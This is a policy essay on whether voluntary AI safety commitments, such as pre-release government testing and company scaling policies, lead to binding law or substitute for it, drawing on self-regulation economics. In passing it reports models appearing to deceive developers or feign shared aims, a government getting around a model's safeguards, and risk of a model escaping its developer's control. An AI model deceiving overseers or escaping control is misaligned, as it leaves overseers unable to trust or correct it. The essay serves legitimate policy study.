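# Whether narrow AI safety commitments entrench a weak regime or lead to stronger ones

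## What a narrow AI safety commitment is and what it could lead to

A narrow AI safety commitment is a promise that covers only part of the danger from advanced AI, or that is not legally binding. AI companies and governments have made many such promises since 2023, especially to test AI models before release. Some people expect these promises to lead to binding rules, while others expect them to take the place of binding rules, because legislators may feel less need to act if companies are already doing something. Anyone deciding whether to support a partial measure while a stronger one is out of reach has to guess which will happen.

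### A pledge to allow testing

On May 5, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Government staff can evaluate the companies' models before public release, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST. Developers often hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do without them. The testers look for a short list of dangers, which Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identifies as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

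If the testers find something alarming, the company may fix the model, delay it or release it as it is. NIST mentions "voluntary product improvements" but no duty to make them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements of this kind in August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the government's role after a test under those agreements was also to "provide feedback". The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, and Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that such memoranda have no binding legal force.

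Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before release. The models tested are frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. The exact cutoff can matter a good deal. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien) notes that the pledges the White House obtained from seven companies in July 2023 applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, that wording excluded every model already on the market.

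Companies also make their own promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky described their basic form as an "if-then commitment", meaning that if a model has a certain ability, certain protections must be in place. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

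Lawyers and political scientists would call all of this soft law, meaning guidance or pledges without legal penalty, whereas courts or agencies can enforce hard law. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, treated the difference as one of degree. For them, hard law has precise wording, a binding obligation, and a third party with authority over the rules. Soft law weakens one or more of these, and they stressed that states and firms often prefer it. Codification, which turns a voluntary practice into a legal duty, has already happened to some extent, since the company frameworks influenced binding rules in the European Union, California and New York.

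### How a commitment can be narrow

The CAISI agreements are narrow in several ways, and a later law might fix one without changing the others.

A commitment may cover few risks. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. A model counts as a "covered frontier model" based only on its skill at cyber operations, so one that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

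A commitment may also be narrow because it has few parties or little breadth, where breadth means the share of firms or states taking part. Two companies signed in 2024. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that every major US frontier laboratory had joined, counting five: Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list doesn't include Meta or any Chinese developer.

A commitment can also be narrow in its legal force. Trump's order says it does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggested that taking part, though voluntary, may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks its reputation and invites national security scrutiny.

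Verification is a separate weakness. In most company pledges, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the laboratories write the commitment, define the risk, choose the test and interpret the result, and they can revise all of this on their own. Government testing partly fixes this because someone outside the company tests the model, but people outside the government can still verify little. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Officials finished the framework under Trump's order in August 2026, but it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

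Lastly, testing may come without any power to stop a release. Ee and O'Brien noted that in the 2023 pledges the companies promised red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, but did not explain how the results would affect the decision to release. In June 2026, the US administration did not prevent the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, although US agencies had had it for several weeks and several officials had raised concerns, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026). That same week, the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals after the government found a way around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone. The government could therefore restrict the model using other powers, even though the testing scheme gave it no power to stop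 the release.

Hard law can be narrow too. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would make testing and outside evaluation compulsory for the largest developers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would go much further than a pledge in legal force and verification, but only slightly further in the power to stop a model.

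### Four things that can happen next

A narrow commitment leads to a stronger measure if it makes that measure more likely or brings it about sooner. It becomes a substitute if people who would have demanded or passed the stronger measure settle for the weak one. Entrenchment means that the weak regime then lasts longer, or stays weaker, than it would have without the commitment. Forestalling is the particular case in which voluntary action makes a law less likely to pass. Ee and O'Brien (2023) described the two possibilities as a building block for regulation and a blocker of it. The same question arises in international law, where Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, classified hard and soft law as alternatives, complements or antagonists.

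Besides leading to stronger rules or blocking them, a narrow commitment can lapse or have no effect on later rules. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety framework and dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate. It cited collective action problems, roughly the difficulty of stopping alone while rivals continue. In other cases, later rules are adopted or rejected for reasons unrelated to the commitment. Such a commitment may still do some good, since a tester can find a flaw and a company can fix it without any legislation.

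How long a pledge lasts is a poor guide to whether it entrenched a weak regime or led to a stronger one. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) records that the 2023 White House pledges were to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. If Congress had passed such a law the next year, the pledges would have ended early, as planned. A pledge still in place after ten years may be a success, or it may have prevented something better from replacing it.

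A single commitment can also lead to stronger rules in one area and substitute for them in another. A pledge to test and report, for example, might help pass a law on reporting while reducing support for a law on who may stop a release.

### Naming the larger goal

All of this assumes some stronger regime to compare the pledge with. People who worry about weak commitments have different regimes in mind, though they often speak as if they shared one.

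The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to do the checking. His American AI Security Act, introduced with Representative Mike Lawler on November 10, 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency 30 days with a covered model, extendable by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, unless the government missed its own deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists mandatory kill switches and bans on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence,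 among the ideas with some support in both parties. Safety advocates are similarly divided. The forum post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* describes one camp that is content with voluntary commitments and another that wants binding standards like those for medicines, which cannot be sold until independent experts approve them.

If Congress passed a law requiring yearly outside audits and nothing more, the institute would have what it asked for, and could fairly say that the voluntary audits in the White House accord of September 2026 had led to something stronger. The law would not satisfy Gottheimer, who has argued that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Someone who wants superintelligence banned would call the law a failure, and perhaps a harmful one if legislators then thought they had dealt with AI.

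A single bill can advance one regulatory goal and set back another. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, which is called preemption. The draft is a large gain for an advocate of federal blocking power, but it could be the worst available result for someone who wants to keep strict state laws. We therefore can't answer whether the pledges led to stronger regulation without specifying which regulation and, preferably, by what date. The date matters because a measure that looks like a substitute for stronger regulation after three years may look like a first step toward it after fifteen.

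### The missing comparison

Even with the goal fixed, it is hard to tell whether a narrow commitment led to a stronger regime or entrenched a weak one. Either claim requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the commitment, and only what happened can be observed.

Trump's June order shows the difficulty. A draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order gave 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If the window is still 30 days and still voluntary in 2030, a critic could say that the order kept American testing weak by reducing pressure for more. But resistance to a longer window predates the order, and might have kept testing just as weak, or prevented it altogether, without it. Partial regimes tend to appear where full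 ones were unattainable, so a weak regime that lasts is not necessarily the cause of the weakness.

Political scientists call this selection bias, and they have debated it at length in the case of treaties. States mostly comply with the treaties they sign. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether this is because treaties constrain states or because they screen them, meaning that the conditions that lead states to sign also lead them to comply. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The constraining power of international treaties*, agreed that the problem was real but argued that a treaty can do both, so evidence of screening does not disprove constraint. Signatories that keep an AI pledge may likewise have promised only what they already did. Depth is how far a commitment goes beyond what the parties would do anyway, so such a pledge would have little of it.

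Selection can make pledges seem to block or encourage laws even when they have no effect. If governments accept pledges mainly where industry is strong enough to defeat a law, laws will be rarer where there are pledges. Laws will instead tend to follow pledges if companies sign mainly when they see a law coming.

The reasons that the people involved gave are one kind of evidence that reduces the doubt. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the pledges as steps to take "now" while the administration worked on regulatory action. This is weak evidence of intent, since few governments would announce a pledge as a way of avoiding regulation. A legislator's statement that the pledge was a reason to vote against a bill is stronger evidence, and so is an internal company memo that nobody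 expected to become public.

Timing also helps, but less than one might hope. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) observed that the 2024 testing agreements came amid a push for regulation that included a contested California bill. The May 2026 agreements came one day after reports that the Trump administration was considering mandatory review. The companies may have signed to head off something stricter, or the same worry about more capable models may have moved both companies and officials. Dates can still rule out some explanations. If a bill's text was complete before a pledge existed, the pledge can't have led to its drafting.

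Researchers can get closer to the missing comparison by finding two problems or places that are alike in most respects but had different early commitments, then checking whether their later rules diverged. The ozone and climate treaties are a well-known pair. No two cases match fully, and each remaining difference could also explain a divergence in the later rules.

Only experiments remove selection by design. A researcher tells only a randomly chosen half of a group that an industry has begun to regulate itself, then asks everyone whether they support a law. Since chance alone decides who hears about the pledge, hearing about it caused any difference between the halves that is larger than chance would produce. However, answering a questionnaire is very different from voting in Congress.

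## What supporters and critics expect AI testing pledges to become

Few promoters of AI testing pledges claim that pledges are enough. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 White House pledges, said officials knew at the time that pledges alone would fall short, and that President Biden issued an executive order for that reason (Sanger, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, 2026). Supporters think a pledge improves the chances of a good law, while critics think it reduces them. Others see self-regulation itself as a step forward.

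### Pledges as a route to law

Holden Karnofsky has made the supporters' most detailed case, mainly in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In its worked example, the "if" is a model that can coach someone with no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, with a substantial chance of success (say, more than 10 percent). The "then" is that the company may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A company that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

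People who disagree about whether or when an AI model will need protections can sign the same pledge, because it requires little more than running tests until such a model exists. If one appears next year, the protections take effect then.

Karnofsky expected the purely voluntary stage to last one or two years, while companies published commitments and found out which tests were practical. Formal industry standards and outside audits would come next, and policymakers might be able to write regulations based on proven practices about two years on, around the autumn of 2026. He wanted those regulations to be stricter than anything companies would impose on themselves. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

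Supporters expect pledges to help a later law in several ways, one of which is by giving people experience with testing. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that helped develop the company frameworks, makes this case in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It expected companies to run into many practical problems and solve them, after which regulators could draw on their methods and hire their staff.

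A pledge also gives legislators rules that companies have already tried. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford (2025) offered the precedent of aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through their industry associations that later formed the basis of Federal Aviation Administration rules. For AI, Wildeford imagined one company's internal policy growing into a joint pledge with government and then into common industry practice. Legislators would codify the practice if too few firms followed it or if it proved too weak. Trying rules first is useful because untested rules can go wrong. Wildeford's example is the National Environmental Policy Act, whose full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects.

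A company that already pays for testing may want its rivals to pay for it too. Consistent with this, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law that requires annual outside audits, as Beier and MacCarthy noted in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (2026). Hubinger, who works at Anthropic and helped draft its responsible scaling policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that governments are very good at handling cases where 80 percent of companies have accepted a safety standard and the other 20 percent are going ahead without it.

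But firms' support depends on the law and its terms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint that a frontier developer published in June 2026. The blueprint would write recent state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law and then preempt the states. Whether it is progress or an obstacle depends, as with the Senate draft, on the larger goal.

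In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) judged the company frameworks against what would probably happen without them. Christiano, who contributed much of the thinking behind the frameworks, believed they made effective regulation more likely and would otherwise have had "significant reservations" about them. This was partly because, in the settings where Christiano had seen people discuss voluntary policies, the most likely alternative to a pledge was less action, not a law. Someone who thinks a law was within reach will judge the same pledge quite differently.

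By February 2026 Karnofsky had joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its framework. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he wrote that requiring developers to have some such framework is a substantial part of the most promising AI regulation that has passed or come close. He saw nothing close to passing that would require specific, ambitious protections or a pause under set conditions. He concluded that regulators find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. He now puts more hope in getting companies to adopt protections that don't slow them down, which laws can then require one by one.

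This is a considerable retreat from the hope that companies could make an ambitious regime more likely to become law by endorsing it on paper. It also gives critics an argument, because if law follows practice that closely, companies in effect decide how much the law can require.

### The dispute over responsible scaling policies

A responsible scaling policy is a safety framework that states which model abilities a company can handle with its current protections, and when it would have to stop building more capable models until those protections improve. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Within weeks, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (Campos, 2023) set out critics' main objections, drawing on work in European and international standards bodies.

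Campos's technical objection was that the policies set no limit on acceptable risk. US nuclear regulators require a reactor design to keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Anthropic described certain dangers as "unlikely" in its policy, and Campos pointed out that this could mean one in ten or one in a thousand. If an "unlikely" disaster happened, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

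Campos predicted that companies would lobby governments to adopt the weak version of the framework, arguing that pausing was unrealistic and would harm innovation. He expected policymakers to have trouble telling the weak version from a strong one, because the difference lies in details that the policies don't quantify. They would probably choose the weak version, since it appears to offer safety without slowing progress. He wanted each company's policy to state that governments should not adopt it as public policy and to point to measures that would be sufficient, but he did not ask companies to drop their policies.

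Supporters answered that a first version could be tightened later, and Campos asked for an example from any industry of that happening within five years. The one example he could think of was aviation, where tightening took decades and a series of crashes. Wildeford, whose favourite precedent is aviation, conceded that it also supports the critics, noting that airlines had decades to develop their standards and that a large enough AI disaster might leave no opportunity to learn from it.

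A commenter replied that Campos's essay addressed the wrong question, since everyone agreed that the policies were insufficient. The commenter was more concerned with whether writing them into law would make better laws easier or harder to pass later. The commenter thought it would make them easier to pass, because AI's growing economic importance would keep creating chances to legislate, and suspected that Campos expected AI to advance too fast for a second chance. Legislators have had several chances in the three years since, as the state laws show. That counts against the idea of a single opportunity, but it doesn't settle whether the early policies made the later laws stronger or weaker.

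The two sides also disagreed about an escape clause. METR had suggested that a company might keep scaling despite unacceptable danger if its rivals posed a greater danger and it had exhausted its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Campos called this the "white knight clause" and said it defeated the commitment, because every company regards itself as one of the good ones. He also doubted that a duty to inform the authorities would restrain anyone if the authorities were so inattentive that a white knight was needed.

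Karnofsky's later account, written from inside Anthropic, supports Campos on the last point. Anthropic turned on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of helping novices make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after efforts that included a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time unable to show that the risk is either low or high, and he thinks a company that declared an emergency during that time would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm.

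METR states on its 2023 page that it does not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". It reworded that paragraph a month after publication because readers worried that METR would seem to endorse such a substitute.

### What it costs to break a pledge

In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write frameworks of this kind. The Center for AI Safety responded in its *AI Safety Newsletter #36* under the heading "Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient". It argued that companies could break the commitments without serious repercussions, and that the pursuit of profit would weaken even good intentions.

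A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries called this an oversimplification. A company that abandons a public promise looks untrustworthy to regulators, customers and its own employees. If it used the promise to sell a product, it may be liable for deceptive advertising, and if its shares trade publicly, shareholders may sue over misleading statements. Large organisations also find it easier to set up a safety team than to dismantle one. Wildeford added that in negligence cases, courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by looking at what similar companies do, so a widely kept pledge can raise the standard for firms that never signed it.

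Companies have withdrawn AI pledges more than once despite these consequences. Google promised in 2018 to keep its AI out of weapons and surveillance, then withdrew the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) how far the company had broken its word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development halted, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in Anthropic's policy. Commenters discussed his remark on a forum copy of Mowshowitz's piece.

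Making a promise hard to break can also cause a problem that neither side stressed in 2023. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the top thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down on its own. Karnofsky says this put enormous pressure on the company to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think it made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure. When a company tests its own models, a stricter promise can lead it to test less honestly. This supports using outside testers at least as much as it supports loosening the promises.

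In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the research organisation GovAI narrowly preferred an honest policy to one that a company would not follow in practice. It also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

### Attention and political energy

The Center for AI Safety argued that company frameworks were useful as one layer of defence but did not deserve most of the safety movement's political effort. In its view, the returns on that effort had been diminishing since the White House pledges of 2023, and it preferred legal duties on AI chip designers, chip manufacturers and cloud providers. On this view, a pledge could do harm even if no legislator heard of it, because advocates spent time on it that they could have spent working for a law.

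People who want a pause or a ban usually go further and say that pledges calm the public. One commenter on Christiano's essay wrote that the policies distract from efforts to prevent harm, create a perception of safety without actual safety, and help companies capture their regulators. Another, replying to Hubinger in defence of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, wrote that a company that pauses until it considers itself safe faces the same competitive pressure to resume that it had faced not to pause. The commenter argued that if the limits are going to come from outside anyway, advocates should ask for a stronger rule, under which nobody builds the next generation of models before showing outsiders that it is safe.

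*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* uses the supporters' own method, the if-then commitment, to criticize their position. It imagines thresholds that people might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive its developers or to pretend to share their aims. Models have since done such things or come close, and no company has paused. This raises the suspicion that developers will tend to set thresholds slightly beyond what their current models can do.

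Hubinger answered the claim that small wins use up attention by arguing that people gain influence when they are seen to get things done. He cited research on American presidents, whose legislative successes tend to lead to further successes. The comparison may not carry over well to small advocacy groups. A president who wins a vote still has an agenda, a party and a staff, while a small group may find that its members and donors regard the matter as settled. Hubinger also thought that "pause" was too vague a request for a government to act on, whereas a government could act on "adopt a policy like this one".

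### Self-regulation as a lasting arrangement

It is harder to find anyone who wants AI governance to stop at pledges. Londoño (2026), a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, comes closest in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, about the accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026. He called the accord a positive step in many ways and said that it charts a path toward a self-regulation standard, but added that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

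The case for stopping there would be that a company policy is easier to amend than a statute. Wildeford's worry about environmental reviews and Karnofsky's about rigid commitments both apply more strongly to statutes for that reason, although both of them want regulation eventually. Londoño also thinks self-regulation has to be visible. In August 2026 he criticised the government's unpublished testing framework, asking in the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026) how people could know that models were safe when they knew neither the tests nor the results.

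Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may be planning a permanent arrangement. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, they reportedly intend to set up a body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. FINRA's model also relies on government. Federal law requires most brokers to join such a body, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it, so a close copy would need legislation.

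Critics of a lasting arrangement object mainly to who sets the terms. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, complained that the September accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. Sanger noted that drug makers can't approve their own drugs and Boeing can't certify its own planes. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) accepts soft law as a beginning but warns that treating it as permanent leads to a decade of pledges without enforceable accountability.

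### The developer who would rather not be bound

Even if every current signatory keeps its pledge, a voluntary regime can't bind a developer that doesn't want to be bound, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). The laboratories cooperating today seem willing, but they may change their minds, and the next one may be reckless or controlled by a foreign adversary. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, added that the problem gets worse by itself, because a company that holds itself to a stricter standard falls behind those that don't.

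Karnofsky had conceded most of this in 2024, but he pointed out that it applies to nearly every way of reducing AI risk, including regulation, as long as enforcement is incomplete. A US law would bind a reluctant American company but would have much less effect on a laboratory abroad, which is why Fauchet wants a global agreement.

The Just Security article nevertheless regards the voluntary scheme as useful groundwork for a mandatory one. President Trump's June order directs agencies to build a classified benchmark for hacking ability, which a mandatory regime would also need. Hacking ability can be tested fairly objectively, since a model either exploits a vulnerability or doesn't. The article objects only that the administration refused to make review compulsory. It is therefore consistent to believe that pledges don't restrain those unwilling to comply and still expect them to lead to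 a law.

### What each view predicts

If pledges lead to laws, we should expect those laws to borrow the pledges' tests and definitions, and companies that kept the pledges to lobby for the laws or at least not fight them. We should also expect the laws to cover firms that never signed, and to arrive sooner than in comparable fields without a pledge. In his revised view, Karnofsky also expects laws to mostly require no more than the leading firms already do. A law that required a costly protection no firm had tried would be evidence against this view.

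If pledges substitute for laws, we would expect legislators to cite them as reasons to vote against a bill, and support for a law to fall once people hear that an industry has promised to behave. We would also expect companies to offer pledges when a law looks likely and lose interest when the threat passes. Campos's version of the argument predicts that a law may well pass but will copy the pledge's weak text, and that nobody will tighten it within about five years unless there is a disaster. A law that closely resembles an earlier pledge therefore fits both Campos's view and the supporters' view. Distinguishing between them requires knowing whether a stricter text had a real chance of passing at the time.

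The argument about political energy is a prediction about what happens to advocates after a partial win. Their membership, funding and access to officials should shrink if the Center for AI Safety and the pause campaigners are right, and grow if Hubinger is right.

Self-regulation could work in the long run only if companies kept their promises even when doing so was expensive, and if outsiders could check that they had. According to the Just Security argument, the trouble will come from firms that never joined or that left. If members broke their promises unnoticed, that would be a different problem, and wider membership would not solve it.

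## Whether voluntary action weakens support for law: a model and experiments

Firms often tighten their own rules when threatened with a law. Economists have modelled when this leads the law's supporters to give up. Other researchers have told randomly chosen people about a voluntary or mild measure, then asked whether they still want a strict one. Most of this work is about pollution, and none of the experiments concerned AI. But the experiments do test the critics' claim that pledges take the place of laws, and they avoid the selection problems of case histories.

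### How a pledge can forestall a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled a contest between firms that pollute and citizens who want a law to stop them. The citizens can get the law only by fighting for it, which takes money, time and organisation. If the firms voluntarily clean up enough beforehand, the law would add too little to justify that effort, and the citizens don't fight for it.

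For example, suppose a law is worth 10 to campaigners, and a fight that is certain to win it costs them 4. They fight and gain 6. If firms offer a pledge worth 6, the law would add only 4 to what campaigners already have. The fight would still cost 4, so they would gain nothing by fighting. In general, campaigners fight only when L − P is greater than F, where L is the value of the law, P the value of the pledge and F the cost of the fight. An industry that wants to offer the smallest pledge that will prevent the law will therefore offer one worth L − F.

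| Illustrative case | What the law would add | Cost of the fight | Do campaigners fight? | What they end up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 10 | 4 | Yes | 6 |
| Pledge worth 3 | 7 | 4 | Yes | 6 |
| Pledge worth 6 | 4 | 4 | No | 6 |
| Pledge worth 6 that also makes the fight easier | 4 | 2 | Yes | 8 |
| Pledge that seems worth 6 but is really worth 1 | 4, as they see it | 4 | No | 1 |

Economists more often study how firms deter competitors by making market entry less rewarding. In this model, firms deter campaigners by spending money to make them better off. If the fight happened anyway, the firms would have spent that money for nothing.

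The size of the pledge depends on how much it would cost the campaigners to fight for the law. If they were well organised and the fight cost them only 1, the firms would have to offer a pledge worth 9, nearly as much as the law itself. If the fight cost 10 or more, the firms would not have to offer anything. We'd therefore expect a shallow pledge from an industry that sees little threat of a law, and it needn't involve any deception.

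Maxwell and colleagues tested part of this against data on releases of toxic chemicals. They treated growth in conservation group membership as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that it led firms to reduce their releases. This supports the claim that firms act voluntarily when they feel threatened by regulation more than it supports the claim that their action then stops a law, which is the claim that matters most for AI pledges. Membership is also an imperfect measure of the threat of regulation, since members may put pressure on local factories in ways other than pushing for regulation.

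Campaigners are rarely certain to win. If they had only an even chance in the example, fighting would be worth 5 to them on average and cost 4, so they would still fight. But a pledge worth just 2 would stop them, because the law would then add only 8, and half of 8 is exactly what the fight costs. A small pledge can therefore end a campaign when the legislature is deadlocked. Campaigners could reasonably accept it, since the pledge gives them 2 and they could expect to gain only 1 by fighting. Christiano defended the company frameworks on similar grounds, arguing that the likely alternative to them was less action, not a law.

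### Whether the public loses

In the basic model, campaigners don't lose when a pledge forestalls a law. They end up with 6 whether they fight for the law or accept the pledge, because a pledge that left them any worse off would not have stopped them from fighting. Thomas Lyon, one of the model's three authors, argued more generally in Regulation's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003) that political fights are expensive for everyone and often produce inflexible rules. In his account, if voluntary action is insufficient, citizens can still press for a law with the resources they saved by not fighting earlier. They may even get a stronger law by building on what the industry has already done.

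The argument depends on campaigners knowing what the pledge is worth. In the last row of the table, they call off the fight because they believe the pledge is worth 6, but it delivers only 1, which leaves them 5 worse off than if they had fought. The law professors Dana and Nadler similarly argue in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) that the benefits of self-regulation depend on the initiative being genuine and not just "greenwashing". AI pledges are unusually hard for outsiders to value because the companies or the government often keep the tests and results to themselves.

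Lyon also assumed that campaigners can resume the fight later at the same cost. The Center for AI Safety and the pause campaigners doubt this, arguing that partial wins drain political energy. Suppose some campaigners drift away after the pledge, and a new fight would cost 5 instead of 4. The industry could then weaken its pledge from 6 to 5 without provoking a new fight. This would be gradual entrenchment, in which a pledge that was a fair bargain when the firms made it gets worse as the threat of a new fight fades.

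### When a pledge makes a law easier to win

A pledge can also reduce the cost of the fight. In the table, a pledge worth 6 stops the campaign when the fight costs 4. If the same pledge lowers the cost to 2, the campaigners fight and finish with 8, more than they would have had without a pledge.

The cost can fall because a pledge reveals information. Opponents of a regulation usually argue that it would be ruinously expensive or technically impossible. A company that voluntarily does what the regulation would require undermines this argument, and legislators may find its example more convincing than lobbyists' arguments. Lyon cited DuPont's 1988 offer to stop making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Many people credited that offer with bringing about tighter international rules.

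DuPont stood to gain from those rules because it was ahead in making substitutes. Lyon therefore distinguished between a single company trying to get ahead of its rivals, which may want a law because it would impose costs on less prepared competitors, and an industry acting together to protect itself, which usually wants to avoid one. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is an example of the second. By this reasoning, one AI laboratory with an unusually strict policy would be a better sign for future law than a joint pledge by every laboratory.

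Governments also run voluntary schemes, which Lyon thought worked differently from industry pledges. In the United States, these government schemes tended to appear when there was no serious threat of regulation, because political resistance had already defeated stronger measures. President Clinton's administration proposed taxes on energy in early 1993 and abandoned them by June. The climate plan it presented later that year relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes to promote energy efficiency.

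Such a programme can't have caused the defeat that came before it. But Lyon pointed out that if companies expect the government to offer a friendly voluntary programme whenever a bill fails, they have more reason to make the bill fail and less reason to regulate themselves in the meantime. The harm then comes from the government's habit of offering programmes after a defeat, so studying any single programme would not reveal it.

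One climate policy of President George W. Bush's administration gave companies the opposite incentive. The administration promised that firms that cut emissions early would get credit for it if mandatory limits were ever introduced. The credits would be worth something only if a law passed, so companies that had earned them had a reason to want one. The aluminium producer Alcoa had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5 percent from their 1990 level. One of its executives, describing the company's decision to testify in favour of mandatory climate legislation, stressed that the legislation should take past reductions into account. Lyon still thought the credits were a poor substitute for an immediate cap on emissions, because companies would claim credit for reductions they would have made anyway.

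### Boycotts and regulators

Campaigners can also pressure companies directly, without asking for a law, which Egorov and Harstad (2017) call "private politics". In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, they added this to the theory by modelling firms, activists who can organise a boycott, and a regulator who may or may not be active.

Their results depend heavily on whether there is an active regulator. Without one, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and private politics helps activists at the firms' expense. When there is one, firms regulate themselves to forestall public rules, and private politics helps the firms and harms the activists. This reversal makes sense because activists lose nothing by settling with a company if the government is indifferent, but may be giving up a regulation if they could have had one.

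Egorov and Harstad also found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Delays can do serious harm even if the final rules are just as good, particularly when a technology changes quickly.

This suggests that the same AI safety pledge could be harmless in one country and harmful in another. A published safety framework displaces little where no legislature is considering AI, but it could displace a law where the government is ready to pass one. It is often unclear which situation a company faces, because governments threaten regulation more often than they enact it.

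### Testing the idea on voters, activists and officials

Economic models assume that people weigh up a pledge and respond sensibly. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) uses "preempt" to mean what is here called forestalling. It tested how people actually respond, through experiments on three groups that demand environmental regulation: voters, activists recruited with the help of the bird conservation society Audubon, and government officials.

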